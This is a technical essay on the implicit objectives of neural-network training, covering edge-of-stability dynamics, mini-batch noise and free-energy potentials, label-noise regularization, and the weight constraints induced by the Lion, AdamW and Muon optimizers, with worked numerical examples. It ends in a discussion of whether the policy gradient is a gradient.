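For full RMSProp, they find that ν tends toward a value determined by the Hessian and the gradient at the current weights, although the algorithm never computes the Hessian. Until ν reaches that value, it depends on the history of the run, so two runs can pass through the same weights and then move in different directions.

This complicates the search for a descended function. The flow for the simplified version moves through the combined space of weights and ν. Cohen and colleagues note that it isn't a gradient flow, so it doesn't immediately suggest a function that always falls. In one limit, though, their equations do supply one for full RMSProp. When η is large and the running average has a short memory, the flow is approximately

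dw/dt = −P⁻¹∇(L + (η²/4) tr P).

Here P is the diagonal matrix with the smallest trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) that keeps training stable at the current weights, and its inverse contains the step sizes. Since P⁻¹ has positive entries on its diagonal, L + (η²/4) tr P decreases along the whole path. The loss L alone can rise, because the penalty can move the weights in a direction that increases L.

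In this limit, the function being descended is the stated loss plus a curvature penalty whose strength depends on the learning rate. That would be a clear example of an implicit regularizer belonging in the objective. However, the argument depends on conditions where the approximation is weakest. Cohen and colleagues report that the flow becomes less accurate at large learning rates and expect it to break down when the memory is too short.

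### When the weights never settle

In the two-weight network, no solution has a sharpness below 2, so training cannot settle at any solution when the learning rate η is above 1. If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and each step replaces their common value x with x − η(x³ − x). Hofmann shows that, for learning rates between 1 and about 1.236, this rule has a cycle in which the weights alternate between two points, and nearby runs converge to it. With η = 1.2, a run from (0.9, 0.9) ends up alternating between (1.140, 1.140) and (0.731, 0.731), where the loss is 0.045 and 0.108 respectively.

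No function of the weights can keep falling on this run, because the weights return to the same values every two steps. Averaging over pairs of steps doesn't help, since the averages are constant. Under Conley's theorem a function can stay constant on a cycle, but it can't under a test that requires it to fall until the weights stop moving. Once the variation class includes η = 1.2, every candidate fails that test, including schemas that take η as an input. One can extend the test to treat a cycle as a kind of rest, or conclude that training at this learning rate isn't optimizing anything after the first few steps.

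Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, proposes a function that handles rest and alternation together. It takes two points x and y in the space of weights:

A(x, y) = L(x) + L(y) − |x − y|²/(2η).

Litman calls this function the edge coupling. Its derivative with respect to x is zero exactly when y = x − η∇L(x), which means that a step of gradient descent takes x to y. Its derivative with respect to y is zero exactly when a step takes y to x. If both are zero, either x and y are the same resting point or training alternates between them. The critical points of the loss, where its gradient is zero, include the resting points but not the alternating pairs.

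The resting points of gradient descent don't depend on the learning rate, but the alternating pairs do, as *Variational Structure at the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out. In the two-weight network with η = 1.1, training alternates between common values of 1.116 and 0.815 instead of 1.140 and 0.731. A function that encodes these pairs for every learning rate therefore has to be a schema.

Litman also uses the coupling to explain why the limit 2/η keeps appearing. The loss falls on a step only if the curvature along that step, averaged with more weight on the beginning, is below 2/η. In the run from (2, 1) with η = 0.6, the limit is 3.33. The averaged curvature is 3.69 on the first step, where the loss rises, and 1.95 on the second, where it falls. Litman then adds up the changes in loss over a whole run. The loss can fall only by a finite amount, so if the sum of the squared step lengths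 grows without bound, some steps must have averaged curvature close to 2/η or above it.

A run that settles quickly doesn't meet this condition. The run with η = 0.6 ends at a sharpness of 2.15 and never returns to the limit. Litman acknowledges that the theorem does not predict how long training stays near 2/η or how the loss falls during that time. The theorem also requires a smooth loss, which excludes ReLU networks unless they are smoothed.

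Training doesn't reduce the edge coupling, so the edge coupling isn't the objective that accounts for large steps. In the run with η = 0.6, the coupling for successive pairs of weights is −0.181, −0.160 and −0.001, rising toward 0 as the loss falls to 0. The same happens with the loss ½Sx² whenever ηS is between 1 and 2.

Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, rewrite the coupling in terms of the midpoint of two successive weight vectors and half the difference between them, which measures the oscillation. In their continuous model, training lowers the coupling by moving the midpoint and raises it by changing the oscillation. So at any given learning rate, a single function underlies training, but training doesn't simply minimize or maximize it.

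They also recover the central flow from the coupling. They approximate the loss around the midpoint by its value, slope and curvature there, and choose the oscillation that maximizes the coupling. If the sharpness is below 2/η, the maximum occurs with no oscillation, and the coupling equals L. If the sharpness is above 2/η, a larger oscillation always increases the coupling, so the maximum is infinite. The result is again a function of one weight vector, equal to the stated loss where the sharpness is at most 2/η and infinite elsewhere. Averaging out the oscillation thus restores an objective that depends only on the weights and the learning rate.

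Regis and Chewi derive similar flows for momentum and for Adam, and report that these track real training on small networks. The functions behind these flows need more inputs. For RMSProp, the coupling takes ν as well as the two weight vectors, and for gradient descent with momentum it takes two positions and two momenta. The second weight vector adds no information in plain gradient descent, because the first determines it, but ν and the momenta do add information. A function of the weights alone therefore leaves out part of the state, as it does with the velocity in the continuous version of momentum.

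Even the precision of the computer's arithmetic affects the path. Before the edge of stability, oscillation in the sharpest direction should decay to almost nothing. Regis and Chewi found that in their experiments it stays around 10⁻⁸ because the computer rounds the weights each time it stores them. When the sharpness passes 2/η, the oscillation grows from this rounding error, so the error helps determine when the sharpness starts to fall. Their flow matched the timing of real runs only after they kept its oscillation from shrinking below a similar level.

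## Mini-batch noise

Rounding errors disturb each step slightly, but mini-batches disturb it much more, because each one gives a different estimate of the gradient. Two runs that start from the same weights but draw different batches separate at the first step. The loss can also rise from one step to the next when the learning rate is far too small to reach the edge of stability.

### What can fall when steps are random

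Because of mini-batch noise, no function of w in the one-weight model with losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)² is certain to fall on every step. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on the first example takes w to 0.9w + 0.1, and a step on the second takes it to 0.9w − 0.1. If w is −0.0526, drawing the first example moves it to 0.0526, and then drawing the second moves it back. A function that fell on both steps would have to be lower at each of these points than at the other, which is impossible. The same argument rules out a function that always falls for any training process whose random draws can return the weights to an earlier value.

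Each step lowers the loss on the example it uses, here by a factor of 0.81. But the seed decides which example that is, and an objective schema can't take the seed as an input. So the loss on the current example is a different objective at each step.

Descent in expectation also eventually stops. Over many runs, w settles into a steady distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.23. After that, each step leaves the average of any function of w over the runs unchanged, provided the average is finite. So if a function falls in expectation at some of the weights the runs keep visiting, it must rise at others. Only a quantity that describes the whole distribution of weights over many runs can keep falling.

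### A potential for the whole distribution

The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference*. It has four steps:

1. They replace the separate training steps with a continuous random process, the stochastic differential equation dθ = −∇L dt + √(2TD) dW. Here W is Brownian motion (continuous random jitter), and D is the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples. T is η/2b, where η is the learning rate and b the batch size. It plays the part of a temperature, since raising it makes the weights jitter more.
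2. They assume that the distribution of weights settles into a unique steady state, ρₛₛ.
3. They define a potential Φ = −T log ρₛₛ, up to a constant, so Φ is low where runs spend most of their time.
4. They define the free energy F of any distribution of weights as its average Φ minus T times its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. They prove that F falls until the distribution reaches the steady state.

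In the one-weight model, D is 1 and T is 0.05. The steady state of the equation is a normal distribution with variance 0.05 (exactly 0.053 for the discrete steps), and Φ is ½w², the stated loss without its constant. If many runs start around 0 with a variance of 0.01, their average loss rises from 0.505 to 0.525 as they spread out. F, measured from its minimum, falls from 0.020 to 0 because the gain in entropy outweighs the rise in loss. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) draws the same analogy with thermodynamics, in which the free energy reduces to the loss at zero temperature.

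Chaudhari and Soatto also prove that Φ equals the stated loss only if the noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction. The bowl L = ½(x² + 4y²) shows what happens otherwise. Let each example have a target (p, q) and the loss ½(x − p)² + 2(y − q)². In every dataset below, the average loss is L plus a constant.

| Targets of the examples | Variance of the gradient in x and in y | Φ |
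|---|---|---|
| (±1, ±¼), all four | 1 and 1 | ½(x² + 4y²) |
| (±1, ±½), all four | 1 and 4 | ½(x² + y²) |
| (±1, ±1), all four | 1 and 16 | ½(x² + ¼y²) |
| (1, ½) and (−1, −½) only | 1 and 4, fully correlated | 1.39(x² + y²) − 2.22xy |

With targets (±1, ±½), Φ is half the squared distance to the minimum. Varying the starting weights could not rule out this rival objective. Noise does determine how much an error in y counts relative to an error in x, but through the scatter of the targets, not the stated loss.

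With only the targets (1, ½) and (−1, −½), the noise also drives the weights in loops. Chaudhari and Soatto split −∇L into a part that pulls toward lower Φ and a leftover force j. Here j pushes the weights around the ellipses on which Φ is constant, completing a circuit in about 31 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The proof that F falls relies on the further assumption that j has zero divergence, meaning that it neither spreads runs out nor gathers them together. This holds automatically in the bowl but not in general.

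### What the fall of F shows

F is T times the relative entropy between the current distribution and the steady state. Relative entropy measures how easily one could tell two distributions apart from samples, and it never rises in a Markov process (one whose next state depends only on the present state and chance). When two distributions go through the same random step, seeing the states both before and after it makes them no easier to tell apart than seeing only the states before, because the step is the same for both. Seeing only the states after the step gives less information than seeing both, so it can't make the distributions easier to tell apart either.

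So the relative entropy falls whatever j is, even in processes that nobody would say have an objective. Suppose a token moves around three rooms, going clockwise with probability ½ at each step and otherwise staying put. In the steady state it is equally likely to be in each room. If it starts in a known room, the relative entropy falls from 1.10 to 0.41 after one step and 0.06 after two, while the token keeps circling. As with the converse Lyapunov theorems, a falling function is weak evidence of an objective.

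Splitting F into an average potential and an entropy adds little by itself, because Chaudhari and Soatto define Φ from the steady state. The split is more informative when we can calculate Φ without observing any runs, as in the table, where Φ follows from the loss and the noise.

They also claim that Φ depends only on the architecture and the dataset, not on the learning rate or batch size. If so, it would survive variations that change the modified loss of the previous section. The claim holds for their equation in the bowl, but it fails for a single weight whose noise D varies with w. The steady state then gives

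Φ(w) = ∫ L′(w)/D(w) dw + (η/2b) log D(w),

and the last term depends on both settings unless D is constant. Their own results also conflict on this point. They say that the distance between the critical points of Φ and those of the loss grows in proportion to η/b, but the critical points of the loss don't move, so those of Φ must. And even where the claim holds for the equation, it is only approximate for real steps. With targets (±1, ±½) and a learning rate of 0.1, the equation gives both weights a variance of 0.05, while the actual variances are 0.053 for x and 0.063 for y.

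The assumption of a unique steady state is more troublesome. If a network can fit every example exactly, each mini-batch gradient is zero at a solution. Damian, Ma and Lee point out in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* that ordinary mini-batch training then stays at any zero-loss solution, however poor. Each solution is therefore a separate steady state, and the starting weights help determine which one a run reaches. The definition can also fail if there is too little noise. With the targets (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the bowl has no noise in the y direction, so all runs collapse onto the line y = 0 and Φ is infinite everywhere else.

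### Noise and loops in small networks

Chaudhari and Soatto measured D in small networks for recognizing handwritten digits and photographs, the largest with about 27,000 weights. Between 0.3% and 2% of its eigenvalues were distinguishable from zero, so the noise was confined to a small part of the weight space. This is good evidence that the stated loss and Φ differ in these networks, if Φ exists. The eigenvalues were nearly the same at 20%, 40% and 100% of the way through training, which they take to mean that D is nearly constant. But D could still change if its eigenvectors rotated while its eigenvalues stayed the same.

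To look for loops, they trained an even smaller network on 7-by-7-pixel images of digits for 100,000 epochs (passes through the data) and discarded the first 1,000. The changes in the weights from one epoch to the next had slow periodic components, whereas purely random jitter would contain all frequencies equally. The weights also stayed correlated over long stretches. The size of the full gradient shrank only about threefold.

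This is consistent with a circulating force but doesn't establish one. Weights that drift along a nearly flat valley also stay correlated for a long time, and the periodic components did not form sharp peaks. The theory behind the loops is also incomplete, since a force with zero divergence need not produce closed paths in more than two dimensions. In one illustration, runs circle a saddle point under isotropic noise, but the force field there is not the gradient of any loss. If it were, the paper's theorem would make Φ equal to that loss, and the runs would not circle.

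They acknowledge that people usually train deep networks for only a few epochs, in discrete steps. A function that describes where runs settle after 100,000 epochs may poorly describe a run that stops after ten.

### Sharpness below the limit

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) notes that sharpness hovers at 2/η only when each training step uses the full dataset. With mini-batches, sharpness levels off below 2/η, and smaller batches lower it further.

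Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, find that a different quantity, batch sharpness, does settle near 2/η. It is the curvature of each mini-batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches with more weight on those with larger gradients. Suppose a single weight w has two examples with losses ½w² and 4.5w². The average loss has a curvature of 5, so full-batch training is stable up to a learning rate of 0.4. The batch sharpness for single examples is 8.9, because the steeper example has much larger gradients. At a learning rate of 0.3, a full-batch step multiplies w by −0.5, but a step on a single example multiplies it by 0.7 or −1.7. With single examples, the average loss therefore grows by 69% per step in expectation. The stated loss passes the test at this learning rate with the full batch and fails with batches of one.

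In their experiments on small photographs with three kinds of network, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there regardless of batch size. They also prove that, up to terms of order η², an average step lowers the loss on its own batch only if batch sharpness is at most 2/η. Training therefore stays near the point where an average step stops reducing even that loss.

Oscillation alone does not show that training has reached this regime, as *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) also points out. Andreyev and Beneventano distinguish oscillation caused by noise from oscillation caused by curvature by asking what would happen if the settings changed. If the learning rate rises, noise-driven oscillation gets larger and settles again. In the one-weight model with targets 1 and −1, doubling the learning rate to 0.2 raises the variance of w from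 0.053 to 0.111, with no other effect. When the oscillation is curvature-driven, raising the learning rate throws the weights into a different region, and the loss spikes on the way. The two kinds can look alike in a single run, so telling them apart can require a counterfactual test.

Why does the full-batch sharpness stop short of 2/η? Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, extend the explanation for full-batch training, in which oscillation across a valley pushes the weights toward flatter ground. Noise supplies some of that oscillation, so the upward and downward pushes on the sharpness balance earlier. They estimate the sharpness at the balance as

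2/η − ηβσ²/(4α),

where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise in the steepest direction, α measures how strongly training raises the sharpness, and β how strongly oscillation lowers it. In the valley ½yx² − y with η = 0.1, both α and β are 1. Noise with a variance of 40 then lowers the balance from 20 to about 19.

If α and β stayed fixed, the gap would be roughly inversely proportional to the batch size. Andreyev and Beneventano found no such power law in their runs, but both results can be right because α and β depend on the path, which depends on the batch size. Liao and colleagues also prove that mini-batch training stays close to a reference path plus a random displacement, for a limited time and when only one direction is at the limit. The loss falls along the reference path while the sharpness stays at or below 2/η. The constrained objective from full-batch training therefore still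 partly applies, but only to the reference path, and the real weights keep moving off it.

Andreyev and Beneventano doubt that stochastic differential equations can describe this behavior, because such equations usually include the average curvature but not how it varies between batches. They compared ordinary mini-batches of 16 with full-batch gradients plus artificial noise. Like ordinary mini-batches, randomly reweighting the examples, which keeps the mini-batch structure, held the sharpness well below 2/η. Noise of equal strength in every direction and independent noise on each weight did not. They tested only image classification, without momentum.

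### Contradictory labels

Mini-batch noise fades as a network comes to fit every example, but it persists if the examples contradict each other. For example, suppose the two-weight network is trained on two examples with the same input, 1, and targets 1.5 and 0.5, and each step uses one of them at random. The average loss is ½(ab − 1)² + 0.125, so the solutions are still the weights with ab = 1, but each step pulls ab toward 1.5 or 0.5.

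In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020) study this situation as label noise, a fresh random error added to the label at every step. They point out that this is equivalent to ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a dataset that contains copies of each example with contradictory labels.

Each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²g², where g is the difference between the product and the target. When the targets agree, g soon vanishes and a² − b² stops shrinking, but when they differ, g never settles at zero and the shrinking continues. The table gives approximate averages for a learning rate of 0.1.

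| | Run from (2, 1) | Run from (2, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| a² − b² at the end, target always 1 | 2.96 | 3.95 |
| a² − b² after 1,000 steps, targets 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| a² + b² at the matching solution, target always 1 | 3.57 | 4.43 |
| a² + b² at the matching solution, targets 1.5 and 0.5 | 2.01 | 2.01 |

The loss nearly reaches its minimum within a few dozen steps. The weights then move slowly along the curve of solutions toward (1, 1), the flattest solution nearby. The sum of squares failed the test as an objective for the whole run, but training does reduce it once the loss is near its minimum.

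Blanc and colleagues show that this happens in smooth networks of any shape trained with the squared loss. The implicit regularizer is the squared length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights, averaged over the training examples. In the two-weight network it is a² + b². Training stays near a zero-error solution only if moving to neighbouring solutions cannot lower this regularizer to first order. The mechanism is similar to the one at the edge of stability, but it does not need a large learning rate. The push toward flatter regions is weaker than the pull of the loss by a factor of η, so halving the learning rate makes the drift take about four times as many steps.

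They report that label noise produces simple models "independent of network initialization". In one experiment, they trained small ReLU networks on 12 points in a plane. Five random starts without label noise led to five noticeably different curves through the points, while ten starts with it led to similar, simpler curves. In another experiment, they tried to recover a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. They started from the identity matrix, far from the tiny weights that recovery normally needs. The error on new measurements went to zero only with label noise.

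The theorem describes local behaviour, so the starting point can still decide which minimum of the regularizer a run approaches. In the two-weight network, some starting points lead toward (1, 1) and others toward (−1, −1). The effect requires an output that is nonlinear in the weights. If a model predicts w₁ + w₂, the gradient of its output is (1, 1) everywhere, so the regularizer is constant and label noise leaves w₁ − w₂ at its initial value.

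Blanc and colleagues' theorem also guarantees only a small movement away from a bad solution. Damian and colleagues extend it to long runs, showing that training with label noise gets close to a stationary point of L + λR, where λ is ησ²/b and σ² is the variance of the label noise. For small learning rates, R is a quarter of the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its curvatures). At larger learning rates, R penalizes the steepest directions more heavily.

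They prove that L + λR decreases from each point to the next in a sequence of reference points, with the actual weights jittering around them. This is not a decrease in the loss at the actual weights, and the jitter can easily hide it. In the two-weight run from (2, 1), λR falls by about 0.011 in total, while noise keeps the average loss about 0.014 above its floor even at the end.

L + λR qualifies as an objective schema because it does not depend on the starting weights or the seed. It passes the averaged test over a fairly wide variation class, since a descent hidden by jitter still appears in the averages. That class excludes learning rates close to the stability limit, and the proof requires a smooth network and a start near a zero-loss solution. Damian and colleagues ran experiments starting from solutions with perfect training accuracy but poor accuracy on new examples. Label noise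 moved the weights to flatter solutions that did better there.

### When noise does not favour flatness

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, argue that noisy training has "no inherent preference for flatter minima". They work with the modified loss for mini-batches and interpret its penalty on the batch gradients as an entropy. In the two-weight network with contradictory targets, this penalty is the same as the one given by Damian and colleagues' formula at small learning rates.

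"Training seeks flat solutions" and "training reduces the average squared gradient of a batch" lead to different predictions when a network has several outputs with unequal noise. Ziyin and colleagues solve a two-layer linear network exactly. For two outputs whose labels have noise variances of 1 and 0.01, their formula gives a solution with about 2.3 times the total curvature of the flattest one, because low noise on one output creates only weak pressure to shrink the large weights in the layer next to it. With equal noise on both outputs, the formula gives the flattest solution. The claim about flatness therefore holds for a variation class in which all the labels are equally noisy, but fails when the class includes labels with unequal noise. The claim about squared gradients holds for both classes.

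The entropy term also removes some of the influence of the starting weights. Under gradient flow, a² − b² is constant because rescaling a and b in opposite directions leaves the output unchanged. Ziyin and colleagues prove that the modified loss breaks such symmetries, so its minima no longer form curves of equally good solutions. They describe the dynamics as irreversible, erasing information about the starting weights. In the linear networks they study, two networks trained on different versions of the same data end up with hidden layers that are the same except for rotation and scale.

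Ziyin and colleagues' evidence for larger networks is more mixed. When they lowered the learning rate partway through training an image classifier, the size of the batch gradients rose, as expected if the penalty on them had weakened. They say only the entropic loss can explain this, but a lower learning rate also raises the sharpness limit, and Andreyev and Beneventano saw sharpness start to climb again after the same change. In one of Ziyin and colleagues' runs, the entropy eventually increased, which they attribute to higher-order terms that their formula omits.

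### One pass through the data

Most of these results concern training that uses the same examples many times. Training that uses each example once, which lowered the expected loss on new examples in the convex problems of Kale and colleagues, is also noisy. But the network then has no fixed set of examples to fit exactly, so the noise need not die away. If the labels are partly unpredictable, each new example brings its own independent label error, which is what label noise adds artificially.

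This suggests that an implicit regularizer could operate in one-pass training too, but the theorems don't prove it, because they assume a fixed training set and a solution with zero error. A one-pass run may also be too short. In the two-weight network, the drift toward flat solutions takes about 1/(η²σ²) steps, which is 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and four million at 0.001. A run that ends before then would reduce the expected loss but barely begin to reduce the regularizer.

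Comparing small and large batches in one-pass training, where every batch is new, would help settle this, provided both kinds of run take the same number of steps. If they ended at similar weights, noise would have had little effect on where training goes, and the expected loss would better describe what these runs descend. If small batches consistently ended in flatter regions of the loss, that would support a noise-dependent term in the objective.

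## Training rules with an unstated objective, or with none

Weight decay can also change what training reduces without appearing in the loss. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In plain gradient descent this is the same as adding a penalty to the loss, because the step w − η(∇L + λw) is a gradient step on L + (λ/2)|w|², where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. But commonly used optimizers rescale the gradient and usually apply the decay outside that rescaling, which is called decoupled weight decay. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (2026) points out that the effective objective is then not clear in advance.

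### Lion

The Lion optimizer is a good test case because nobody designed it to minimize a particular function. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, found it through an evolutionary search over programs. They started from AdamW (Adam with decoupled weight decay) and repeatedly copied a successful program and changed one statement at random. They scored each program by how well a small network trained with it did on validation data. None of two million randomly generated programs was as good as AdamW, but the evolutionary search found better ones, and Lion is a simplified version of one.

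Lion keeps a running average m of the downhill direction for each weight. If g is the current gradient for a weight x, the rule is

m ← β₂m − (1 − β₂)g

x ← x + η(sign(β₁m − (1 − β₁)g) − λx),

where the second line uses the old m. By default β₁ is 0.9 and β₂ is 0.99. The sign is +1 or −1, so every weight gets a push of the same size however steep the loss is.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) show in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts* that this rule minimizes the loss while keeping every weight at or below 1/λ in absolute value. One of their examples has the loss (x₁ − 1.5)² + x₂², which is lowest at (1.5, 0). The table compares Lion's solution, ignoring jitter from the finite steps, with the one an ordinary penalty would give.

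| λ | Largest weight allowed | Minimum of L + (λ/2)\|x\|² | Lion's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | (1.2, 0) | (1.5, 0) |
| 1.5 | 0.667 | (0.857, 0) | (0.667, 0) |

With λ = 0.5 the decay has no effect on the solution, because the minimum is already inside the box of allowed weights. Multiplying the loss by 10 also distinguishes the two accounts. It would move the minimum of the penalized loss, but Lion would take the same path, because the signs don't change.

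The limit comes from the arithmetic of the update. Lion's second line is equivalent to

x ← (1 − ηλ)x + ηλ(±1/λ),

so each step moves a weight a small part of the way toward 1/λ or −1/λ. A weight inside the limits can't leave them, and the excess of a weight outside them shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − ηλ per step. This would be true even if the signs were random, so finding all the weights inside the box doesn't show that training is minimizing anything.

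The evidence for an objective is what happens to the loss inside the box. Because momentum can carry the weights uphill for a while, the loss itself doesn't always fall there. Chen, Liu and colleagues therefore look for a Lyapunov function, one that falls along every trajectory, of the weights and momentum together. Up to a constant factor, it is

H = L + c Σ(|mᵢ| − λxᵢmᵢ),

where c is a positive constant that depends on the settings. Each term in the sum is λ|mᵢ| times the distance from xᵢ to the wall that its momentum points toward, so it is never negative inside the box. When they calculate how fast H changes in continuous time, the parts that could be positive cancel. H therefore never rises, and the rise in L while the weights coast uphill is always paid for by a fall in the momentum term. For given weights, the lowest value that H can take over all possible momenta is L, so they conclude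 that minimizing H amounts to minimizing L inside the box. With finite steps the proof gives this only up to an error proportional to the learning rate.

The stated loss fails the test if the variation class includes starts outside the box. Suppose λ is 1.5 and training starts at (1.5, 0), the minimum of the loss. The decay pulls the first weight down to 0.667, and the loss rises from 0 to 0.694 and stays there. The stated loss still fails if we average over steps. A two-stage rule passes. It first reduces the distance to the box, then reduces the loss inside it, with the momentum term included or averaged out. This rule resembles the constrained objective at the edge of stability, except that the boundary there depended on the learning rate and here depends only on λ.

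Chen, Liu and colleagues checked the limit on an image classifier, ResNet-18. With λ = 10, all the weights were between −0.1 and 0.1 within about 200 steps. With λ = 20, they were soon between −0.05 and 0.05, and with λ = 0 they kept growing. The limit therefore changed with λ, but at λ = 20 it was the same under two methods of choosing the starting weights.

These values of λ are large, however. The program search started from a version of AdamW with λ = 0.01, which would correspond to a limit of 100, far above the size of ordinary network weights. If no weight comes near the limit, the constrained objective and the stated loss have the same minima, so runs at that λ alone can't distinguish them.

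### AdamW and Muon

AdamW divides the running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that if AdamW converges, it converges to a KKT point of the loss under the same limit of 1/λ on each weight. At a KKT (Karush-Kuhn-Tucker) point, no small movement within the limits lowers the loss to first order. Each weight either has a zero gradient or is at a limit it would have to pass to lower the loss.

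If the weights converge and one of them still has a nonzero gradient g, its average gradient approaches g and the square root approaches |g|, so the push has size 1. The decay must balance this push for the weight to stay still, so λ|x| = 1. If the gradient is zero, Xie and Li need a separate argument to show that the average push is at most 1. That argument requires β₁ ≤ β₂, and they give an example with β₁ > β₂ where AdamW converges outside the limits.

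This result is weaker than Lion's because it describes where a run ends (selection) but doesn't supply a function that decreases during the run (descent). The theorem also assumes that each step uses the full dataset, and it doesn't cover runs that stop before converging. The second gap matters at the default settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. Xie and Li trained a small two-layer transformer on text, using the full dataset at every step. The largest weight stayed within the limit when (β₁, β₂) was (0.99, 0.99), (0.999, 0.999) or (0.9, 0.95), but exceeded it at the defaults, even though they satisfy β₁ ≤ β₂.

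This happens because the average gradient adapts faster than the square root of the average squared gradient. Suppose a gradient jumps from almost nothing to a steady value. Ten steps later, at the default settings, the average gradient has reached 65% of that value but the square root only about 10%, so the push is about 6.5 instead of 1. The square root takes on the order of a thousand steps to catch up. In these runs, with λ = 1, the decay needs only about 300 steps to take full effect, so a weight can respond to the oversized pushes before they average out.

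Mini-batch noise can keep AdamW's weights well below the limit of 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. When Xie and Li used half the dataset in each batch, the largest weight still approached 1/λ, but they doubt that it would with much noisier gradients. If a gradient averages 1 with a standard deviation of 10, Adam's normalized update averages only about 0.1, so the weight settles at about a tenth of the limit. More generally, if the noise has a constant standard deviation σ much larger than the average gradient g, the normalized update is about −g/σ, and the weight x settles where g + σλx = 0, which is the minimum of the loss plus an ordinary penalty of ½σλx². So AdamW's objective may be close to a box constraint when batches are large and close to a soft penalty when they are small, with a strength that depends on how noisy each weight's gradient is.

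*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that frontier training is now shifting to Muon, which treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values measure those amounts. Muon sets all the singular values of the momentum matrix to 1 and uses the result as the push, with decoupled weight decay. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) analyzes Muon in the framework used for Lion. Replacing Lion's sign function with another suitable function changes the constraint, and for Muon the constraint is that the largest singular value of the weight matrix is at most 1/λ.

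Their proof again uses two Lyapunov functions. Outside the allowed set, the amount by which the largest singular value exceeds 1/λ shrinks exponentially as long as η is below 1/λ. Inside the set, a function of the weights and momentum decreases even though the loss goes up and down. They conclude that, under certain conditions, the weights converge to a KKT point "regardless of initialization", with mini-batches as well as the full dataset. The learning rates must shrink toward zero slowly enough that their sum is infinite.

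| Optimizer | What must be at most 1/λ | What the proof requires |
|---|---|---|
| Lion | Each weight | Infinitely small steps, or an error proportional to η |
| AdamW | Each weight | Full dataset, β₁ ≤ β₂, a run that converges |
| Muon | Largest singular value of each weight matrix | Shrinking learning rates, η below 1/λ |

In all three results, the size of the limit depends only on λ, and the optimizer determines which measure of the weights it applies to. A 2-by-2 matrix with every entry equal to 1/λ satisfies Lion's constraint, but its largest singular value is 2/λ, twice what Muon allows. So none of these constraints passes the test if the variation class includes a change of optimizer. The schema "reduce the loss while the weights stay within 1/λ, measured in the way that fits the optimizer's steps" does better, but it takes the optimizer as an input.

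Xie and Li show that, without momentum, this schema is the older Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which finds the allowed point where a linear approximation of the loss is lowest and moves part of the way toward it. Sfyraki and Wang (2025) established the same for Muon with stochastic gradients. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) notes that their result describes the whole trajectory rather than the direction of a single step.

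The optimizer can even change within one run. *LionMuon* (2026) alternates the two rules, so successive steps move the weights toward points in different constraint sets. Muon's set lies inside Lion's box because no entry of a matrix is larger than its largest singular value. Both kinds of step therefore move the weights toward points in the box. Once inside it, the weights can't leave, but Lion steps can take them out of Muon's smaller set.

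*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) proves that the zero-loss weights that Lion and its relatives can reach are exactly the ones that satisfy the constraint. For each such solution, the proof constructs a run that starts there with no momentum and stays there. If any starting point is allowed, then, the constraint is the only restriction on where a run can end. The result doesn't settle whether runs from the small random weights used in practice favour some of these solutions over others.

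### Rules that are not gradients

Every rule in this section so far has an objective, although none follows the gradient of a fixed function. This is possible because a rule can lower a function without following its gradient.

A rule gives a velocity (u, v) at each point (x, y). If this velocity is the gradient of some smooth function f, then u is the slope of f in x and v is its slope in y. The rate at which u changes with y and the rate at which v changes with x are then the same second derivative of f, so these cross-derivatives must be equal. The rescaled bowl from earlier fails this condition. Its loss is ½(x² + 4y²), and the matrix with rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) turned the ordinary velocity into

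(u, v) = (−x − 3.6y, −0.9x − 4y).

The cross-derivatives are −3.6 and −0.9. Because they differ, this velocity is not the gradient of any function, or the negative of one. The loss still falls from every starting point, because a velocity only needs a downhill component to lower a function. It doesn't have to match the function's negative gradient in direction and size.

Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, found unequal cross-derivatives in a widely used reinforcement learning method. The method trains an agent's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, by adjusting the policy's parameters to raise the total reward. Rewards are usually discounted, so that a reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, with γ between 0 and 1. The true gradient of the discounted total discounts the rewards that follow each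 action and also multiplies the contribution of the action at step t by γᵗ. Most implementations leave out the second factor. Nota and Thomas reviewed eight algorithms from a popular library and found that none included it explicitly. Only one of the eight papers introducing these algorithms drew attention to the omission.

Their counterexample is a task with two decisions. In the first situation, the agent continues with probability p or stops. If it continues, it earns a reward of 1 with probability q. Each probability has its own parameter, θ₁ for p and θ₂ for q, through the function p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ₁)) and likewise for q. The undiscounted return is pq. Leaving out the factor gives the update

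(γ p(1 − p)q, p q(1 − q)).

At θ₁ = θ₂ = 0 and γ = ½, the first entry of the update changes with θ₂ at a rate of 0.031, and the second changes with θ₁ at a rate of 0.063. These cross-derivatives also differ at every other point, for any γ below 1. So the update is not the gradient of any function, including the discounted and undiscounted returns.

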